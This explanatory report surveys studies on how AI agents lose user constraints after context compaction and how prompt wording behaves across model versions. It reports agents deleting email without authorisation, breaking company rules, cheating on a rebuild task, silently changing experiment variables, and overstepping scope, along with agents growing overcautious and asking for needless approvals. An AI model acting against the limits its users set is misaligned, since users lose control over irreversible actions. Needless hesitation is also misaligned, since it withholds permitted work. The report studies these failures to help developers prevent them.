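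The amount of email Yue lost is also unclear. The researcher Kate Crawford told an industry conference that the agent deleted the entire inbox (Fortune, 2026), but one command in Yue's screenshot targets older mail that wasn't on a list to keep.

### Compaction under controlled conditions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the case in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

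The summary kept the user's rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the first message after compaction, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned the user's request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional and spam email, so a restated rule would have contradicted the summary's description of the task.

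A difference in behavior before and after compaction may have another cause, because an agent that has read most of an inbox is also closer to the point where it would delete emails. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by making the same request with the full history and with a compacted one. Each of its nine tasks sets a rule, adds routine work, and then asks for something the rule forbids, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer when company policy bans external email. Seven models never broke the rule when they had the full history. After compaction they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never been given a rule.

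Chen also had three other models judge whether the summary still contained the rule in 81 of the compacted runs. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 runs where the summary contained it, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where it was missing. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) supports the same explanation. In areas of work chosen because violations were common there, it reports violations in 0% of runs when the compacted text kept the user's limits and 87% when it left them out.

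These experiments are strong evidence that losing the rule causes the behaviour, but their rates don't predict how often it happens in ordinary use. Chen deliberately made the summaries short. When he raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%.

Whether an agent keeps following its rules can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of Chen's runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries should therefore test again whether the agent follows its rules, even though the agent hasn't changed.

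### What summaries leave out

Eagerness instructions are especially easy to lose, because summaries tend to keep what the agent has to produce and drop how it should behave. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, took 44 real coding sessions from Claude Code and found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

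| What the user specified | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

"Suggest changes but don't make them" belongs in the last two rows. With a different judge model, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%. Salle and colleagues didn't measure whether the missing instructions changed what the agents did.

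Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In a separate test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary, about two from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule is unlikely to return. Models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.73. The agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so this test doesn't show that losing a rule led to cheating.

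A developer who checks only whether the agent finishes its work could miss the problem. Salle and colleagues found that compacting the conversation earlier hardly changed the task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents could reread their progress in files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses in a larger test, where summarisers and other methods of shortening text kept an average of only 17% of constraints. Most of the models were small and open, and the constraint usually appeared once, at the start of 100,000 tokens of other material. Results for GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the material and the summarising prompt. The gap between 17% and 81% is a good reason for developers to measure retention in their own harness.

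Emphasising the rule helps a little. With one summariser, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0%, and adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 18.5%. Using both gave 24.1%, so more emphasis soon stops helping. Shorter conversations helped much more. In one set of agent sessions, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens. Compacting early may not solve this, though, because each extra compaction could lose the rule.

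Where the instruction is stored matters too. Chen put the same company rules in four places and compared three models before and after compaction:

| Location of the rule | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 percentage points |
| User's standing instruction | 50 points |
| Stored memory | 45 points |
| Tool result | 33 points |

The system message was unaffected because the harness did not summarize it. A developer's eagerness instruction will often be protected in this way, but a user's "check with me first", typed halfway through a session, won't be. Chen also found that compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not exposing secrets, by only 6. A model learns in training not to leak passwords, but it has to learn from the conversation that a particular user wants to approve edits.

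### Long conversations and later remarks

An instruction can also weaken while it is still in the conversation. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models read a file of eight formatting rules and then work through a scripted debugging session. Some rules required something, such as an incident number, and others banned something, such as bullet points. In one condition, Gamage also added 20 long tool descriptions to give the models more text to process. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of replies at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included the incident number every time.

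Three of the four models with results for each rule showed this pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule throughout. Failures rose with the amount of text, not with the number of turns. The study covers 4,416 trials, but it is only indirect evidence about eagerness because Gamage didn't test permission to act. The rules also came from a file the agent read, which models may follow less closely than a system prompt, and the final request was for a long report, a format that encourages bullet points.

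If the pattern does extend to agents' actions, an agent is more likely to stop following "don't edit files" than "end by listing your proposed edits for approval". Using both would be an easy precaution, but a developer couldn't use the approval list to check that the ban is working, because an agent could make an edit and still produce the list.

Casual remarks can also change an agent's behaviour. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) describes running experiments with Claude. An offhand comment, or a question he meant to save for later, led Claude to change many variables in the next run without telling him, and he had to find the changes and repeat the work. He largely fixed the problem by writing a skill (a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task) that told Claude to hold variables fixed and try one change at a time. He reports similar trouble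 with GPT and GLM. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that users could label such remarks "for later, don't act on this".

### Conflicting instructions

Long sessions bring more instructions into the conversation, and some of them conflict. Kotha and colleagues' warning that contradictory instructions harm GPT-5's work therefore applies to the whole session, not only the opening prompt. Suppose a user says "only suggest fixes", but the project's instruction file says that no task is finished until the tests pass. Twenty steps later, the agent opens a skill that begins "apply the fix, then run the tests". Each instruction is sensible in its original context. If the model gives all three equal authority, it should make the edit under OpenAI's rule that the later instruction wins.

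A developer can prevent this conflict by writing that a user's limit on editing takes precedence over project files and skills. Without that rule, the model might settle the conflict differently from one session to the next. The experiment on outdated instruction files suggests that one such sentence can have a large effect.

Skills can cause trouble before the agent opens them. *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* (Provencher, September 2026), which gives OpenAI's advice for its coding agent, explains that Codex loads every skill's name and description so that the model can choose among them. Some descriptions contradict each other or are worded so strongly that the model opens the skill too often. For example, the description of a skill meant for database migrations might lead the model to open it for any database work. If a user has too many skills, Codex shortens the descriptions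 to fit, which makes choosing harder. Opening a skill also takes up space in the context window, so the next compaction comes sooner.

### Caution that builds up

A long-running agent can also become too hesitant. Anthropic lists "caution that builds up" among the patterns to watch for in Claude Fable 5.2: agents ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. Anthropic's fixes include removing lines from the notes and rules that agents carry.

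An agent's notes could plausibly make it more cautious over time. Anthropic advises developers to give Fable 5 a place to record lessons from earlier runs, both corrections and approaches that worked, and to have it delete notes that turn out to be wrong. Suppose an agent restarts a shop's server at a busy time, the user complains, and the agent writes "ask before restarting servers". A month later, the user complains about a settings file, and the agent writes "ask before changing settings". Each note is reasonable, but an agent that reads ten of them at the start of a session may infer that this user wants to approve everything.

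Deleting wrong notes doesn't solve this, because a cautious note rarely turns out to be wrong. When the agent asks and the user says yes, the agent has no error to record, and the user has lost only a few seconds. A note that allows too much is more likely to cause a visible mistake and be corrected, so the notes become more cautious over time.

A more precise note, such as "Ask before restarting the shop's server during opening hours", would preserve the lesson without covering every restart. The agent could also record approvals and suggest narrowing the rule after several identical answers. The user should confirm any such change, since otherwise the agent would be expanding its own authority.

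### Keeping an instruction in place

For harnesses that write their own summaries, Anthropic supplies an instruction about what Claude Fable 5.1 should preserve. The summary should include anything the user asked for, ruled out or set as a boundary, "stated exactly", and should stay close to the user's words while condensing the model's own reasoning. This is sensible because an agent can often reconstruct its reasoning from its files, but not what the user said. Anthropic reports that the model responds well to such directions but gives no figures.

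Independent results are less encouraging. Salle and colleagues' harness also included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but the summaries still dropped them. Wang and colleagues tested a prompt written specifically to preserve constraints. It improved retention, but the rate stayed below 40% in ordinary chat conversations. Those tests used other models, so Anthropic's wording may work better with Fable 5.1.

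Storing the rule separately is safer than relying on the summariser to preserve it. Chen had the harness save the exact rule and reinsert it after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens each time. Violations returned to 0% in all seven models. This didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in its original place.

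Wang and colleagues had a small model read each message a user typed during a session and copy any constraint to a list, which the harness added to the summary. The list captured more than 90% of constraints. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the constraint rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%.

The list also has to drop rules that no longer apply. If a user writes "don't act until I tell you to" and later "go ahead", a list that only grows will still contain the first message, and the harness will restore the withdrawn rule after every compaction. The method also works only for rules that somebody has stated, so it misses the preference a user shows by rejecting three edits in a row.

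Another remedy is to repeat the instruction as the agent works. Anthropic offers system messages for this that last one turn. The harness adds a new copy after each set of tool results. Once a later user message exists, Anthropic's software hides the earlier copies from the model, so they use no input tokens. A developer could repeat "propose edits, but don't make them" this way. This keeps the instruction near the end of the model's input, which should help if long conversations weaken it. Gamage reports that repeating the rules early enough restored compliance.

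The harness must add new copies of the instruction instead of moving or rewriting old ones. Recent Claude models return blocks of their reasoning, which the harness sends back with the next request. Anthropic's software then checks that nothing before those blocks has changed. On Fable 5.2, editing an earlier message can make the request fail.

In the inbox experiment, repeating the user's rule reduced the deletions but didn't end them. A repeated instruction can also contradict permission the user gave later, so the harness should stop sending "don't edit" once the user approves the edits. If that is hard to do, "don't edit until the user has approved the change" is safer, but then the approval must also remain in the agent's context after compaction.

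### Auditing instruction files

Developers can remove many contradictions before a session starts. Provencher recommends checking whether tasks still need each line of AGENTS.md, the project instruction file that Codex reads, and asking the model to help. He singles out strong demands for approval, which people often add after an agent has acted without permission. GPT-6 Astra follows such demands closely and may stop when the user would have let it continue. He suggests instead granting permission for a specific safe activity and saying why it is safe. For example, a developer can write that local tests use disposable data and can't reach the live system, so the agent may run them and fix failures its change caused without asking each time.

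Jozefiak (2026), in *I Found 85 Problems in My Agent*, describes an audit in which he read his agent's instructions and reference files aloud, line by line, while the agent checked whether each path, command and tool still existed. He had noticed nothing wrong beforehand, and he thinks a capable model had been working around the outdated lines. This check suits facts better than instructions about how proactive to be, because only the user can say whether they still want to approve every edit.

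For CLAUDE.md, the equivalent file in Claude Code, Anthropic suggests cutting any line whose removal wouldn't cause mistakes, and warns that Claude ignores instructions when the file is bloated. This test works well for routine advice, because a developer can delete a line and see what happens. But a rule such as "never change the billing records without asking" may make no difference for months and then prevent one expensive mistake. Developers should judge such rules by the harm they prevent, and move the most important ones into permissions that the harness enforces.

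## Does the same wording work on the next model?

The same wording often still works after a small update, but an instruction that corrected one model's reluctance can make its successor too proactive if the successor is already more proactive by default.

### "Be thorough" on successive models

In an early example, Cursor tried GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 with a prompt that encouraged thoroughness, which older models had needed. GPT-5 was already thorough, so the prompt made it search too much on small tasks until Cursor softened the wording.

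Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier Claude models, so forceful wording can make them use tools too often. Anthropic suggests changing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to "Use this tool when...". This removes the emphasis but keeps the condition after "when". "If in doubt, use the tool" needs a bigger rewrite because its condition is too broad.

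The problem came back with Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests on a customer-support benchmark, which Martin (2026) describes in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*. The instruction "Be maximally thorough" led Opus 5 to make dozens of unnecessary knowledge-base searches, and "verify twice" made it repeat the order lookup for every refund.

Instructions to check work can also become unnecessary on newer models. For most Claude models, Anthropic still recommends asking the model to verify its answer before it finishes, and says this reliably catches errors in code and maths. For Opus 5, it tells developers to delete such instructions, because the model already checks its work well and they make it check too much. Provencher reports the same change in OpenAI's models. Earlier ones needed encouragement to run tests, but GPT-6 Astra runs them without being told, so the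 old reminder can lead to unnecessary testing.

### Default plus instruction

What an agent does is roughly its default plus the effect of the instruction. Suppose a developer wants a support agent to make about four searches per question. The old model makes two, so the developer adds "be thorough". These invented figures show what could happen on a new model:

| Model | Searches without the instruction | Searches with it |
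|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 4 |
| New model with a higher default | 4 | 6 |
| New model with a higher default that also follows instructions more closely | 4 | 9 |

In both new cases, the developer could get four searches by deleting the old instruction. But a developer who tries the new model only with the old prompt sees six or nine searches, and may add "don't search too much". The prompt then contains two conflicting instructions, which the next model may weigh differently. Running the new model once without the old instruction would have prevented this.

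An instruction's effect doesn't simply add to the model's default behaviour when that behaviour is already rare. OpenAI's written confirmation policy more than halved unwanted outcomes on GPT-5.6 Sol but made little difference on GPT-6 Astra, which rarely caused them anyway. An instruction to hold back can therefore look harmless on a more careful model while causing a different problem, such as needless questions. Unneeded searches are easier to notice than needless questions because they add a charge to the bill.

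### How OpenAI's defaults moved

OpenAI's descriptions of its models alternate between doing too little and doing too much:

| Model | Date | Default behaviour | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Could end its turn too soon | Tell it to keep going |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Explored thoroughly | Soften demands for thoroughness |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Sometimes left long tasks incomplete | Use stronger persistence wording |
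| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Made more tool calls than GPT-5.1 in interactive work | Keep most existing guidance |
| GPT-5.5 | First half of 2026 | Followed prompts literally and worked efficiently | Start again with a short prompt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | Kept working for long stretches | Start with a minimal prompt |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Asked more questions and tested more | Permit safe work and trim demands for tests |
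| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Wrote more concisely; could wait for confirmation | Revisit "be concise" |

OpenAI's advice changed especially sharply with GPT-5.5. According to *OpenAI Publishes Official Prompt Guidance for GPT-5.4*, the guide for GPT-5.4 recommended telling the model not to stop early if another tool call was likely to improve the result materially. OpenAI then advised developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family, not a drop-in replacement for GPT-5.4. It recommended using the smallest prompt that preserves what the product has to do and replacing most step-by-step instructions with a description of the outcome. Older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed help staying on track, but that detail could narrow GPT-5.5's search or make its answers mechanical.

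A developer who kept the GPT-5.4 rule and added the GPT-5.5 retrieval budget would also be giving the model conflicting instructions. The older rule favours another call whenever one would help, while the budget ends the search once the evidence is good enough.

The default level of proactivity changed again between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it designed Astra to be a better collaborator, which makes it more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. Provencher finds that Astra may come back for review after a first implementation, where Sol would have continued. An instruction written to restrain Sol, such as "stop for review after the first version", would therefore reinforce Astra's tendency to stop early.

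OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Sol overstepped in 48% of cases on the company's scope test, without its production safeguards, while Astra overstepped in none. OpenAI sells both models, but this result is still better evidence than an adjective such as "tentative". It also explains why wording written for Sol might be too restrictive for Astra.

OpenAI's advice also changed between models. *OpenAI가 공개한 GPT-6 Astra 공식 활용 가이드* (2026), a Korean developer forum's account of the Astra guide, contrasts it with the guide to GPT-5.6, which mainly advised developers to clear out long system prompts and begin with a minimal one. The Astra guide instead lists five tendencies of the model and gives developers text to adjust each one. Starting with a small prompt is still sensible, but it leaves more of the agent's behaviour to the model's defaults, so developers need to know what those are.

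Even a two-month-old instruction can overcorrect on a newer model. GPT-6 Astra tends to write detailed, heavily formatted replies, so a developer might reasonably have added "be concise" in September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default, and OpenAI tells developers to revisit that instruction when they switch models. If developers keep the instruction, the agent's reports may omit details users need, such as what the agent assumed.

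### How Anthropic's defaults moved

Anthropic's models have also moved in both directions:

| Model | Date | Default behaviour | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 models | 2025 | Did fewer unrequested extras | Ask for extra work explicitly |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | November 2025 and February 2026 | Overused tools under forceful prompts and added extras | Soften the wording and limit scope |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Guessed less and took scope literally | Spell out the scope |
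| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Occasionally acted unasked | State boundaries |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Checked its work unprompted and could widen a task | Delete reminders to verify |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Worked longer on its own | State the finish line |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Sometimes stopped before finishing | Ask it to complete the work |

Anthropic warned users of the Claude 4 models that they might have to request the "above and beyond" behaviour they had liked in earlier versions. Within months, it published instructions to stop Opus 4.5 from building things nobody had requested. A developer who kept "go beyond the basics" in a system prompt written for the Claude 4 models would have made Opus 4.5's overbuilding worse.

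Opus 4.7 then moved the other way and guesses less. gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026) argues that this makes the model more predictable and easier to test, though it is annoying at first. It warns developers against raising effort to compensate, because more reasoning doesn't fix an instruction with the wrong scope. That warning is mostly right, but perhaps too strong as a general rule, since Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 reads requests more literally at lower effort. If a prompt covers only one section of a document and the developer wants the whole document covered, the developer should still fix the prompt first.

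By November 2026, the complaint was about unfinished work. Anthropic reports that, on long tasks, Fable 5.2 sometimes stops at a routine problem like a timeout, or ends its turn by listing the remaining work or offering to continue. This happens more often at low and medium effort. A developer who carried over a low effort setting from an earlier model could easily blame the prompt's wording for stops that the setting had made more likely.

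Smaller models have changed too. Anthropic lists "initiative and scope" among the ways Claude Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September 2026, differs from Sonnet 5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the listed differences from Haiku 4.5 include stopping early in long agent prompts. Developers who use a cheaper model for routine jobs therefore have to retest their instructions on that model too.

Both tables rely mainly on developers' descriptions of their own models, usually without rates, so readers can't tell whether a model that "occasionally" does something does it less than one that "sometimes" does. Guides also concentrate on behaviour that needs correcting, which probably makes the swings between models look larger than they would to most users.

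Some outside evidence suggests that prompts need regular revision. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compares the prompt with earlier versions and concludes that models and products keep changing, so prompts have to change with them. His comparison shows how Anthropic's wording changed, but it can't show how much each change affected the model.

### Testing one prompt on two models

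Martin describes a more controlled test of old wording. Anthropic took a clean customer-support prompt and made six versions, each with one outdated feature:

- a thinking setting that Anthropic had retired
- two contradictory rules about refunds
- a manual scratchpad for reasoning
- "verify twice"
- "be maximally thorough"
- a compulsory six-step procedure

Anthropic ran each version on Opus 4.8, then on Opus 5.5 with only the model's name changed, and then on Opus 5.5 after an automated audit had cleaned up the prompt. On average, changing the model cut costs by about 18%, because input and the reuse of earlier text cost less on Opus 5.5. The audit cut costs by a further 9% and raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

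The accuracy gain came from fixing three faults. Anthropic's software rejected every routing request that used the retired setting, a compatibility problem unrelated to wording. The contradictory rules led Opus 5.5 to withhold four refunds that were due while it asked customers to confirm. On three tickets with the scratchpad, the model wrote its tool call inside its reasoning and never carried it out. Martin doesn't credit any of the gain to removing "be maximally thorough" or "verify twice", so these instructions probably wasted money without making the answers worse.

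Anthropic didn't run the cleaned-up prompts on Opus 4.8, where they might have saved money too, so the test can't show whether the old instructions had become outdated or were poor from the start. Averaging the six versions also hides how much any one sentence mattered.

In a second test, Anthropic found that a prompt that suits one model can contain too little instruction for another. Opus 5 at low effort, with old rituals and contradictory rules removed from the prompt, scored 98.9% on the tickets used for tuning. Sonnet 5 at low effort cost less than half as much per ticket but scored 88.9%. Claude then read the failed tickets and added routing rules and a reference to the refund cap, which raised Sonnet 5's score to 98.9%. The final version scored 90.5% on 14 tickets kept out of the tuning, so the higher score is partly due to tuning on the same tickets. Shorter prompts are a good starting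 point for a new model, but some models need instructions put back.

In Weinberger and Hozez's experiment, only some of the agents edited outside the permitted scope, which is independent evidence that models respond differently to the same wording. But they compared models from different developers, so their results don't show how an instruction's effect changes from one version of a model to the next.

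A direct test would run the old and new models on the same tasks, each with and without the instruction. Detecting a 15-point difference between the instruction's effects on the two models would take about 1,080 runs. That is four times as many as in the earlier comparison of two wordings, because there are four groups instead of two and each has to be twice as large. A developer who only wants to choose a prompt can skip the old model and compare the new one with and without the instruction.

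### Does better instruction-following make wording portable?

In principle, the same wording should work on the next model. If models follow instructions exactly, the result depends more on the wording and less on each model's default behavior.

Some of the developers' advice supports this. Anthropic says existing Fable 5 prompts should perform well on Fable 5.1 without changes, and makes a similar claim about using Sonnet 4.6 prompts on Sonnet 5. OpenAI (2025) said in its GPT-5.2 guide that most guidance for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 still applied. Anthropic's paired instructions to act or to wait have also hardly changed since 2025. However, the developers' assurances are general and come without published rates, and the same guides list behaviour that may need adjusting.

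In other cases, newer models respond more strongly to the same wording. This is part of why Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overuse tools under old prompts. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its previous models and more sensitive to instructions in skills and project files. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing those files because unclear or conflicting guidance can make the model pause.

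The two sets of evidence are compatible if better instruction-following makes accurate wording work better and exaggerated wording work worse. A developer who wrote "you MUST use this tool" because the model kept ignoring a milder request did not want the tool used every time, so the exaggeration worked only while the model partly ignored it.

An instruction should keep working on newer models for longer if it describes the behavior you want instead of which way to change it. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example. Claude Code's system prompt used to include an instruction to write no comments by default, because older models often wrote incorrect ones. The newer instruction is to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has. This can help a model that writes too many comments or one that writes too few, whereas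 "write fewer comments" helps only the first. For exploration, "check for later changes before answering a question about prices" should likewise last longer than "search more".

Even a precise instruction can have bad results, such as "Verify twice", which Opus 5 followed at the developer's expense. Before keeping an instruction, a developer should ask whether they would want the model to follow it exactly in every case it covers.

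Better instruction-following also can't correct behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention. If an older model never stopped at a timeout, the developer probably wrote nothing about timeouts, so Fable 5.2 has no instruction to follow when one occurs.

### Moving a prompt to a new model

Both companies advise developers to remove old instructions before adding new ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic suggests removing older instructions if the model performs better without them. OpenAI offers its suggested instructions for GPT-6.2 as fixes for particular behaviours, to try if developers see those problems in their own product. A developer who copies them all in advance risks correcting faults the agent doesn't have.

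Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that much of the old text no longer helped with coding, but weaker evidence that removing it is safe. Anthropic wrote some of the strong guidance to prevent rare disasters such as deleted files, and a coding evaluation might never include a situation where one could happen. Developers should test those rules separately, on tasks where the agent has a reason to break them.

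Anthropic and OpenAI both offer automated tools that can help by reviewing a prompt for a new model. These tools can find a contradiction, such as one rule to refund every customer within policy and another to escalate every refund, but they can't determine which rule the business wants. A developer should therefore read the proposed changes before accepting them. OpenAI also suggests having Astra name the skill file and quote the line whenever a skill makes it pause, so the developer can check that sentence.

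Effort settings also need retesting on each new model. Anthropic says the levels run in the same order on every model but can involve different amounts of thinking, so it tells developers to repeat their comparison of levels for Fable 5.2. Martin reports that on CursorBench 3.2, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* (Southern, 2026) reports similar advice for Opus 5.5 and a suggestion to reconsider lines such as "think carefully". Osmani explains that Opus 5.5 already thinks before every reply.

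For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead tells developers to start with their current effort level if the model supports it. Developers can follow both this and Anthropic's advice by first comparing the old and new models at the same effort level, to see what changing the model did, and then trying other levels to find which one suits the new model.

In its general guide, Anthropic also tells developers to treat any technique that names a model as measured on that model, and to test it on their own tasks before using it with another. OpenAI gives similar advice about its GPT-6 prompts, which it offers for the whole family although they address behaviour it saw in Astra. This advice matters most for teams that use several models at once. Provencher points out that contributors to a shared project may run different agents, and that guidance that helps Sol or Luna may constrain Astra too much. Such a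 team could keep project facts, such as which tests are safe to run, in the shared file and put eagerness instructions in each model's system prompt.
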